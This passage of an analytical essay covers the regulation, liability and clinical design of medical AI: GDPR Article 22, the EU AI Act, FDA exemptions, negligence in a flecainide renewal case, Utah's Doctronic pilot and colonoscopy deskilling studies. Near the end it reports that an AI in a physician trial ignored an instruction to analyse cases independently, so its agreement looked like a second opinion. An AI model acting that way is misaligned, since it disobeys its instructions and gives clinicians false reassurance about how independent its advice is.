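Article 22 is not limited to credit, and losing access to an operation affects a person at least as much as losing a loan. If surgeons turned down almost every heart transplant candidate whom software rated as high-risk, a patient could argue that the score was the decision, even though a surgeon signed the refusal. The SCHUFA reasoning fits this argument well, because the surgeons would have formal control similar to that of the banks.

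It fits the sepsis experiment badly, because most physicians who saw the software's preferred plan chose something else.

In cases between these, a court would have to decide what it means to draw strongly on a score when the user also has other evidence. A high rate of agreement between the score and the user's decisions is not enough to show that the user drew strongly on it. In the English chest pain clinics, nearly all of the agreement would have happened without the software. A transplant score might also match surgeons' decisions because both reflect the same heart and lung tests. To show that surgeons drew strongly on the score, a patient would need evidence that it changed their decisions.

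SCHUFA produced scores for its own business and sold them to banks, whereas a medical software company often processes patients' data on a hospital's behalf. In that case, the GDPR places the main responsibility on the hospital. If a hospital runs its own software, the patient can ask the hospital directly for an explanation, so the gap in protection that troubled the Court is smaller. The ruling's wording also refers to contracts, so it may not apply to treatment in the same way.

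Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for health data. A solely automated decision may be based on health data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law justifies it by a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. The need to provide medical care, which lets hospitals use health data for ordinary treatment, is not one of these exceptions.

Article 22 could be a serious obstacle for software that adjusts drugs in an emergency. A patient in septic shock may be unable to consent, so if each change to a vasopressor counts as a decision under the article, the hospital would need a specific law that permits the software to act. That would be an odd result if the software were safer than waiting for a physician. A court might avoid it by treating the physician's choice to start the software, within set limits, as the relevant decision, but the SCHUFA judgment does not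 settle whether that reading is correct.

The rules may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article links especially to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

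The FDA considers automation bias to help decide whether software is exempt from regulation. The EU's AI Act requires developers to address it in software that is already regulated. A physician's ability to review the recommendation is therefore part of compliance in the EU, whereas in the US it can exempt the software from device regulation.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so monitoring and a power to stop the system may be enough for software that acts within narrow limits. The article's weakness is that it emphasizes awareness of automation bias, and even full awareness may not make staff much better at resisting it. In the Pakistani trial, physicians did much worse when some of the AI's output was wrong, despite their training.

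Most AI that advises on treatment will count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act classifies AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body, and EU device law generally requires that assessment for software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. This applies even if the physician can review the basis of the advice.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them to two different dates:

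- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which Cobalt confirms includes medical devices.

The earlier date for most AI medical devices was 2 August 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*, so their developers gained a year. The December date can still matter to hospitals because the Act's list of stand-alone systems includes emergency patient triage software.

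The duties may change form by 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. Existing device law and the GDPR apply in the meantime.

### A ranked list and a renewal system under both laws

One product might read a patient's diagnosis, kidney function and other medicines from the record and rank drugs for atrial fibrillation. A cardiologist would see the ranking at a routine appointment and have time to study it. Another product might renew prescriptions without prior approval, as Doctronic's software would in phase two.

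In the United States, the drug list has a good chance of being exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA gives a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation as an example that meets the recommendation condition, provided the software works from a reported diagnosis. If the software analysed the electrical recording of the heartbeat, it would fail the input condition and be classed as a device. The exemption also requires the developer to give the cardiologist enough information to review the ranking.

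The renewal system can't use the exemption when it acts on its own conclusion and no professional reviews the basis for that conclusion beforehand. It's less clear whether the exemption applies in phase one, when a physician approves every renewal and the company could argue that the software only recommends them. But the software also questions the patient, and because it gives the physician a single answer, it would need the FDA's enforcement discretion even if it met every other condition.

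If such a system does not qualify for the exemption, it is still unclear how the FDA would regulate it. Covington notes that the guidance does not address AI-generated renewals. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper would grade devices by their autonomy and the harm their errors could cause, and that it gives prescribing medication as an example of fully autonomous action. The agency is also considering whether to assess such devices somewhat as the profession assesses physicians, first testing their knowledge and safety and then reviewing evidence from clinical use.

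National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no requirements. The FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States have traditionally decided who may practise medicine, and a system that prescribes looks like both a product and a practitioner.

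In the EU, both products would probably be medical devices and high-risk AI. Article 22 of the GDPR separates them more clearly, because on an ordinary reading it would apply to the renewal system if the effect on the patient is significant enough. Reviewing the renewal afterwards would not help much, because the decision would already have taken effect. The company could ask patients for explicit consent when they sign up, but it would also need safeguards, such as the right to have a person intervene. National law would still determine who may prescribe.

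| | Ranked drug list | Renewal without prior approval |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Available if the cardiologist can review the basis and the decision is not urgent | Not available |
| EU device law and AI Act | Probably a high-risk device, with AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 | Probably the same |
| GDPR Article 22 | Arguably applies if cardiologists draw strongly on the ranking | Probably applies; needs explicit consent or a specific law |

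The drug list's status under the US exemption and EU device law depends mainly on its intended use, which regulators can assess before the product goes on sale. Developers need this predictability because they must know which rules to follow before they can see how physicians will use the list. But if cardiologists start prescribing the top drug without reading further, the list keeps its US exemption unless the authorities intervene.

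Under the SCHUFA reasoning, actual reliance counts, so the same ranked list of drugs could be advice at one hospital and an automated decision at another. It could be advice where cardiologists discuss several drugs with each patient and often choose the second or third, but an automated decision where managers require a written justification for every departure from the first. The software's code would be the same at both hospitals, and the company that makes it may not know about the requirement.

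## Who answers for harm

Suppose a woman who takes flecainide for her heart rhythm has a heart attack on a trip and spends a week in a distant hospital. A month later she asks her own hospital's clinic to renew the drug, which could now kill her. The clinic uses renewal software from an outside developer. The software finds a current prescription in the pharmacy records, displays a few general questions that don't bring up the heart attack, and classifies another 90 days of the drug as safe. Two weeks later her heart stops. Paramedics revive her, but she has permanent brain damage.

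This could happen in two ways. A physician could sign a renewal that the software recommends, or the software could send the renewal to the pharmacy without a physician's approval. Either way, her family will want to know why it happened, who was at fault and who will pay for her care.

The person to blame for a harm is often not the one who pays for it or the one who can explain it. A careless physician is to blame, but the hospital will usually pay, because the law generally makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. The developer may be the only one able to explain why the software didn't ask about heart attacks, even if nobody there was careless. Some compensation schemes pay injured patients without finding anyone at fault.

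### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim, the family has to show that someone owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances, so a physician can meet it even when a decision turns out badly.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies English law to clinicians who use AI. English courts start from *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient who suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without a relaxant drug or manual restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about the right method, and the claim failed. Under *Bolam*, a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts is not negligent merely because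 other doctors would have acted differently.

*Bolitho* (1997) limits this protection. A child had died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube. The judges held that professional opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical and defensible basis, and they found that the opinion in that case did.

In the flecainide case, the physician's lawyers might argue, as Utah officials have said, that many physicians ordinarily approve refills from a queue without taking a fresh history. That might satisfy *Bolam*, but under *Bolitho* a court could still reject the practice for this drug, because asking about recent heart attacks takes seconds and missing one can be fatal.

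The American judge Learned Hand put this comparison into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that asking each flecainide patient about heart attacks costs £1 of a physician's time and prevents one £2 million injury in every 20,000 renewals. Then P × L is £100, so the physician should ask. English courts weigh similar considerations without calculating them. Berz points out that the calculation stalls when nobody can estimate P, as often happens with AI whose data and workings are hidden.

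### Following or rejecting the advice

According to Berz, a doctor does not have to follow software just because it is more accurate on average. That duty arises only if regulators have approved the software, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Once those conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the advice needs a reason beyond unease, such as evidence that the software performs badly for this kind of patient.

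A doctor who follows endorsed software has a good initial defence. The defence weakens if the patient falls outside the software's intended use or other evidence contradicts its output. When an error could cause grave harm and the software does not show the reasons for its output, the doctor may have to investigate further before relying on it.

Berz's article covers software that finds patterns in medical data, and excludes generative AI, so it applies to a renewal chatbot only by analogy. By that analogy, the physician who signed the flecainide renewal is in a weak position, because even if NICE had endorsed the software for stable patients, this patient was no longer stable, and one question would probably have revealed that.

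Endorsement is a sensible condition, because a single doctor cannot check the data behind a system. One of Berz's reasons for requiring more than accuracy is less convincing. She argues that software which outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. But as she explains earlier, English law compares doctors with an ordinary competent colleague, so their individual skill usually doesn't matter. Even if it did, her argument would favour relying on the software when the doctor is worse than average.

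The requirement that doctors understand the output could lead a court to conclude that a doctor had the means to spot an error that most doctors would have missed. Berz suggests that a doctor may be liable for ignoring a heatmap that contradicts the software's prediction. But in the trial of biased AI for acute respiratory failure, accurate heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the accuracy they had lost.

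*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, citing a legal analysis, reports that courts still hold clinicians to the existing standard of care and that relying on AI gives them only limited protection after a poor outcome. That standard may change, and Etkin and Joralemon (2026) note in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that legal scholars expect US physicians may one day commit malpractice by failing to consult a good AI tool.

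Physicians may also have to ask about AI advice that patients got on their own. Etkin and Joralemon cite a survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of it. US hospitals already have to ask patients what they take, but this may not reveal a drug that a patient stopped on a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon therefore want physicians to ask directly about chatbots, and think failing to ask may come to be seen as a breach of the standard of care.

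### Missing records

The family needs evidence of what information the software prompted for, what it displayed and what the physician checked. The hospital and the developer hold most of this evidence.

English courts sometimes hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments, so the court judged the claimant's evidence more generously. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court refused to draw an adverse inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz expects the same reasoning to apply to AI. If a hospital should have kept the software's output and didn't, a court may assume the output would have helped the patient.

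The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but patients usually have years to bring a claim. Unless another rule requires a hospital to keep the logs longer, it could delete them before a patient's family sues. Under the reasoning in *Shawe-Lincoln*, a court might not count the missing logs in the family's favour.

### How lay people judge physicians who use AI

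Juries decide many malpractice cases in the United States, so how lay people see AI advice matters to physicians. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a physician's treatment decision harmed a patient. In each story, an AI had recommended standard or non-standard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice.

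When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not judged with similar leniency. This result lessens lawyers' earlier worry that juries would punish physicians for following unusual AI advice.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants considered the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect.

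A radiologist who knows this might order another test whenever the AI flags something, which protects the radiologist but puts many healthy patients through unnecessary tests. The participants' reaction is understandable, since they read only about a case where the AI was right, and not about the false alarms that the same radiologist had correctly dismissed. A real jury would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding.

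### The same renewal on two paths

If a physician signed the flecainide renewal, a US developer could try to defend itself with the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing clinician has met its duty to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon think the rule may still protect developers whose software advises a physician, but some scholars doubt that a physician can warn patients about the risks of a system whose reasoning is hidden.

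The doctrine covers only warnings. If the developer told the hospital that the software could not access hospital records, a failure-to-warn claim might not succeed. The family could still argue that the design was defective because the software did not include a question about heart attacks for flecainide patients.

If no physician stands between the software and the patient, the doctrine does not apply, and the developer owes its duty directly to the patient. Courts have not decided whether the patient's claim would then be for negligence or for a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal district court allowed a product-defect claim over a chatbot, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the decision, and the case did not involve a system that prescribes drugs.

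| | Physician signs | Software issues the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Must explain the signature and may be negligent for not asking about heart disease | Made no decision about this patient, but may answer for the limits set beforehand or for a name on the prescription |
| Hospital | Usually pays for its physician's negligence; may also be at fault for leaving too little time to check | Answers for choosing the software, setting it up and monitoring it |
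| Developer | May blame the physician for missing the error | Cannot point to a physician's approval; may blame the hospital's settings or the patient's answers |

### Defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to claim against a developer on either path. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The family would have to show that the software was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury, but they would not have to show that the developer was careless.

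Defects are hard to prove in software that only the developer can inspect. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can dispute these presumptions, but it cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to the injured person.

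The directive does not guarantee compensation to an injured patient, because software can cause harm without being defective, just as a properly made drug can have a rare side effect. It also leaves claims about a physician's or hospital's carelessness to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, but withdrew it.

### Blame without control

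On the first path, the physician's signature makes the physician easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over it. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton et al., 2024) argues similarly that a clinician can end up liable for a recommendation from a system that a company designed and a hospital bought.

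Clinicians expect to be held liable when AI they rely on contributes to harm. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one English hospital trust. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients even though they relied on AI. A psychiatrist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for harmful advice "because I am the clinician of record". These interviews are evidence of what clinicians fear, but they don't measure how often courts blame the wrong person.

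Official guidance can also shift risk onto clinicians. *Regulating the drafting fiction* examines documents about AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. The documents generally treat a note as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. One English hospital tells patients that clinicians will always review the notes. This assurance comforts patients, but it also makes clinicians responsible for any mistakes that remain, whether or not the hospital gives them time to do the review.

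The obvious reply is that a physician who can refuse to sign is responsible for signing, and nobody forced the physician to renew the flecainide. Berz also argues that AI does not relieve doctors of the duty to give reasons for their decisions. If physicians could avoid responsibility by blaming the software, they would have less reason to check anything, and patients would lose much of the benefit of having a physician involved.

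This reply is right about some cases. If the physician had half a day to review ten renewals and asked the patient no questions, the physician deserves much of the blame. But suppose the hospital schedules 60 renewals an hour and calling a patient takes five minutes. The physician could call at most 12 of the 60 patients, and those calls would take the whole hour. Refusing to sign for the other 48 would protect them from a bad renewal, but it would also leave them without their drugs and get the physician in trouble with the hospital.

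A physician's responsibility should therefore depend on what they could realistically have found out, as well as on their formal power to refuse. In the second case, the physician should have used some of those calls on the most dangerous drugs, including flecainide. The hospital is more to blame, because it set the pace and could have changed it. The developer could have prevented the injury with the least effort, by adding one question for everyone who takes flecainide.

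### When the physician and the software disagree

On the first path, the physician and the software agreed. When they disagree, a hospital can require the physician to defer to the software, let the physician overrule it, or seek a second human opinion.

Deferring to the software is quick and consistent, and it makes most sense where the software has a better record than physicians on the same kind of case. Berz objects that it can mean disregarding facts about the individual patient. Deferring also leaves the physician to answer for a decision that the hospital's rule required.

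Letting physicians overrule the software keeps the decision with someone who can examine the patient and explain the choice. But physicians also reject good advice. The trauma clinicians did, and they would have been more accurate if they had copied the software. A jury may also judge a physician harshly for overruling correct advice.

A second physician may notice something the first missed, but reviews take time, and the second physician may be no better at judging the case. Suppose the software and the first physician disagree in 100 cases, and the software is right in 55, the physician in 35, and neither in 10. Suppose also that when one of them is right, the second physician picks the right one 70% of the time.

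| Rule | Correct decisions in 100 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Defer to the software | 55 |
| Let the first physician overrule it | 35 |
| Ask a second physician | 63 |

The hospital pays for 100 extra reviews and gets eight more correct decisions than it would by deferring. If the second physician picked correctly only 60% of the time, the total would be 54, no better than deferring. The second physician might also find the right answer in some of the ten cases where the other two were wrong, but the table does not account for this.

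Berz suggests that hospitals send disagreements to human review automatically when the stakes are high or the software reports low confidence. This uses limited time well, but it misses cases in which the software reports high confidence in a wrong answer. It also doesn't suit a patient in septic shock, who may need treatment before another physician can arrive. Hospitals have to settle beforehand who decides in such emergencies. Berz's proposed standing panels of doctors, lawyers, ethicists and data scientists could help write these rules, though they couldn't meet in time to decide an emergency case themselves.

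Another option is to tell the patient that the doctor and the machine disagree. Berz warns that patients often can't judge which is more reliable, and shouldn't have to. This objection is strong when the dispute is about a diagnosis, but weaker when both treatments are medically reasonable and the choice depends on how much the patient minds the side effects.

### What the Utah contract promises patients

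On the second path, it matters whether the developer accepts liability. Alan Smith of Utah's medical licensing board has asked who would be liable for harm from an automated refill, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly answers his question, although physicians were still approving every renewal in October 2026.

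The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. It preserves any legal remedy an injured patient has against the company. Doctronic must also protect the two state agencies from having to pay claims that arise from its work.

The agreement preserves existing remedies but does not create new ones. It does not specify whether courts should judge the software as a clinician or as a product, and it does not prevent Doctronic from using its own terms to limit what patients can claim. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises an article in which Michelle Mello pointed out that those terms disclaimed liability for harm. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now have a separate section for the Utah renewals, so this March 2026 criticism may not apply to the current wording.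 *Garcia* also suggests that a disclaimer won't always defeat a claim.

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the policy is meant to hold the software to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. Insurance is better for patients than relying on a young company's assets. But a liability insurer normally pays only what its customer legally owes, up to the policy limit, so patients would still have to establish that Doctronic was liable. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources, but not insurance. Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts have not decided whether the company takes on the responsibility of a signing doctor, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

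JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that Utah law allows agreements like the one between the state and Doctronic to provide for restitution to users. This agreement provides none, so injured patients have to rely on the courts.

The state was more generous about professional discipline. According to Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Doctronic will not face action under Utah's rules on unprofessional conduct as long as it keeps to the contract. The contract's text, however, distinguishes between the software and physicians. For the software, the state waives enforcement of rules on unlawful conduct, chiefly practising without a licence. For a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient, it also waives enforcement of rules on unprofessional conduct.

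The second waiver allows for the possibility that the clinician named on a prescription did not make the decision to prescribe. HealthDay reports that Nolla's acne prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Protection from discipline is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and a patient who reads the name may reasonably think a doctor checked the prescription. It is also unclear whether the waiver covers physicians who review renewals, since they do more than have their names on the prescriptions.

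Patients have to rely mainly on the company for an explanation. The agreement exempts Doctronic's software from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them, so an injured patient might have to sue to see the log of the software's decisions. Overall, Doctronic has accepted responsibility more clearly towards the state than towards its patients.

### When no clinician decided

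Removing the physician can make responsibility clearer. On the second path, the developer wrote the questions, set the rules for referring patients and probably holds the logs. It can't argue that a physician should have caught the mistake, and it can correct the same fault for every other patient. If the law makes the developer pay for harm, it will have a strong reason to correct the fault.

The developer and the hospital may still blame each other. For example, the hospital might have switched off some questions to shorten the interview, or the developer might have built its product on another company's model. A contract between them can settle who pays in each case, but it should not be able to leave the patient without compensation while they argue.

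The standard the software has to meet is also unsettled. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. That suggests comparing it with a competent clinician, whereas under product liability law the test is whether the software was defective. The flecainide renewal would probably fail both tests, because a competent clinician would have asked about heart attacks, and adding that one question would have made the design safer.

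Now suppose the software asks the right question but misreads an ambiguous answer once in 50,000 renewals, less often than careful clinicians do. The software might meet both standards, leaving the patient with the same brain damage and no claim. Careful physicians also injure patients without being negligent, but automation makes such injuries harder to ignore because the company can predict roughly how many patients its software will injure each year. Berz argues that whether this counts as a gap in liability depends on when we think injured people should receive compensation.

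One solution is a no-fault scheme, which Berz suggests considering for limited areas where AI is so opaque that assigning responsibility is impracticable. A small charge on every renewal could go into a fund for injured patients. If one renewal in 100,000 caused an injury that cost $500,000, the charge would be $5, before the cost of running the scheme. Patients would have to show that the renewal injured them, but not that anyone was careless.

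The usual objection is that companies will take less care if they pay the same amount however many injuries their products cause. The fund could instead charge each company according to its injury rate. A developer that halved its rate would then pay $2.50 per renewal instead of $5. This works only if someone finds and counts the injuries, and incident reports like Utah's may miss many of them.

The fund would pay for the woman's care, but it would not explain to her family why she received flecainide after a heart attack. A scheme could require the developer to give the family the log and an explanation in plain language, and to report what it has changed.

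## How to preserve and test clinicians' control

A physician who has to sign 60 renewals an hour may refuse any of them but can't check most of them. To stop the flecainide renewal, the physician would need four things:

1. Authority to refuse, without a reprimand or an hour of paperwork for using it.
2. Time to examine the request before the pharmacy fills it.
3. Information that could reveal the error, such as the distant hospital's discharge letter. The pharmacy record would only repeat what the software already knew.
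4. The skill to see what that information means for the renewal.

If the physician lacks the training, time, information or authority, having the other three doesn't help. Suppose each condition holds for 90% of renewals, independently of the others. All four then hold for only 66% (0.9 to the fourth power). Perfect training would raise that only to 73%, because the physician would still sometimes lack one of the other three.

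A hospital can give clinicians authority and time by changing its rules and schedules. Maintaining their skill is harder, because they may lose it by using the software.

### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video. A common measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

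Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

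The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. Busier endoscopists, or patients with fewer adenomas, could also have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a drop, but they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking.

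The examinations done with AI are a further reason for doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Perhaps the endoscopists had become less attentive even when using the software, but a change in patients or workload would explain the low rates both with and without it.

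van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept that behaviour changed but dispute that this is necessarily harmful. They call it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In their view this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that clinicians need if the software is absent or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

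A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
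|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate without AI was about the same after that period as before it.

Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Its measure also excludes small polyps, which the Polish endoscopists may have missed more often, since they found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software,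 so they may never have come to depend on it.

Other evidence is mildly reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and endoscopists who already detected many adenomas improved. That study was done at one centre, and its team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly reports that the Polish decline mainly affected less experienced endoscopists. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study followed only six people.

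All of these studies concern spotting growths on video. Choosing a treatment for sepsis uses different skills, and physicians might lose them faster, slower or not at all.

As an easy precaution, hospitals can schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the software switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, as does the European Society for Organ Transplantation in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. The society also worries about "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before they have learned to do the task themselves.

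Switching off useful software makes patients' care worse. If the inexperienced Norwegian clinicians had worked without it in one examination out of ten, they would have found polyps in about 0.8 fewer patients per 100. Simulation avoids this harm but takes time that clinicians could spend with patients.

### Recording a first judgement

A physician who sees the software's plan first may never form a separate one. The simplest remedy is to change the order:

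1. The physician reads the case and records a plan, such as half a litre of fluid and no vasopressor.
2. The software analyses the same case without seeing that plan.
3. The screen shows both plans and marks where they differ.
4. The physician keeps or changes the plan, and the record preserves both versions.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) let 70 US physicians use a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or only after answering alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. Those who answered first then gave the AI the case with their answers, and it returned its own diagnoses and a commentary on where the two agreed and disagreed.

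| | Overall score | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% | |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Both groups with AI did significantly better than physicians without it, but the three-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. So the evidence doesn't support the idea that deciding first makes physicians more accurate, at least with advice this good.

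The difference in time was not significant either, until the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Without them, the physician-first group took 92 seconds longer per case. A physician with 30 such cases would need an extra 46 minutes.

The main reason for clinicians to decide before seeing the advice is to catch its errors, but Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the advice. Suppose the advice is right in 90% of cases, and recording a first judgement lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points in those cases. Recording it would then have to raise accuracy by 27 points in the other cases to leave overall accuracy unchanged. That is a large gain, but accuracy can be low enough to allow it. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

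The trial also revealed a problem with the second step. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. An AI that is influenced by the physician's diagnosis gives false reassurance, because its agreement looks like a second opinion. Since the instruction was evidently not enough, designers should withhold the physician's answers until the AI has finished its own analysis.

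Fixed steps can annoy clinicians as well as slow them down. *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* (Clausen, Pant and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a guideline-based prototype with 68 Norwegian psychologists and psychiatrists. One of their main complaints was that it forced them through the steps in order. If a hospital makes physicians record a plan for every routine case, some will type anything to get to the next screen. The hospital would do better to require a first judgement where an error could do serious harm and there is time to think, but not in an emergency.

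### Showing what the list leaves out

Recording a plan before seeing the software's list protects any option the physician has already thought of. The software also has to show its limits, because the physician and the list may both miss an option.

The sepsis software's screen could show the recommended plan and, below it in small type, the other eleven with their estimated death rates. If a rule had excluded a plan, the screen could give the reason. It could also list options the software never evaluates, such as waiting to see how the patient responds to fluid, or comfort care. Ordering one of these should take no more clicks than accepting the recommendation.

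Everett and colleagues built a mild version of this into their software. Physicians had to name three possible diagnoses and three next steps, and the AI offered five diagnoses and seven next steps to broaden their thinking. The trial did not compare these lists with shorter ones, so it can't show whether the extra items helped.

Reading eleven more plans at five seconds each takes about a minute. Designers could avoid this by putting them behind a button, but many physicians might never press it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 12 clinicians working through complex written cases. The clinicians disliked layered or nested screens. Showing the extra plans may also make physicians less accurate, since those in the sepsis experiment did no better with a short list of options than with a single recommendation.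 Showing what the software cannot consider seems the best use of limited space, because a physician can't work that out from the ranking.

### Evidence for and against the clinician's own plan

Software can also help a physician test a plan without proposing one. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller called this approach evaluative AI. The physician enters a hypothesis, and the software searches for evidence for and against it.

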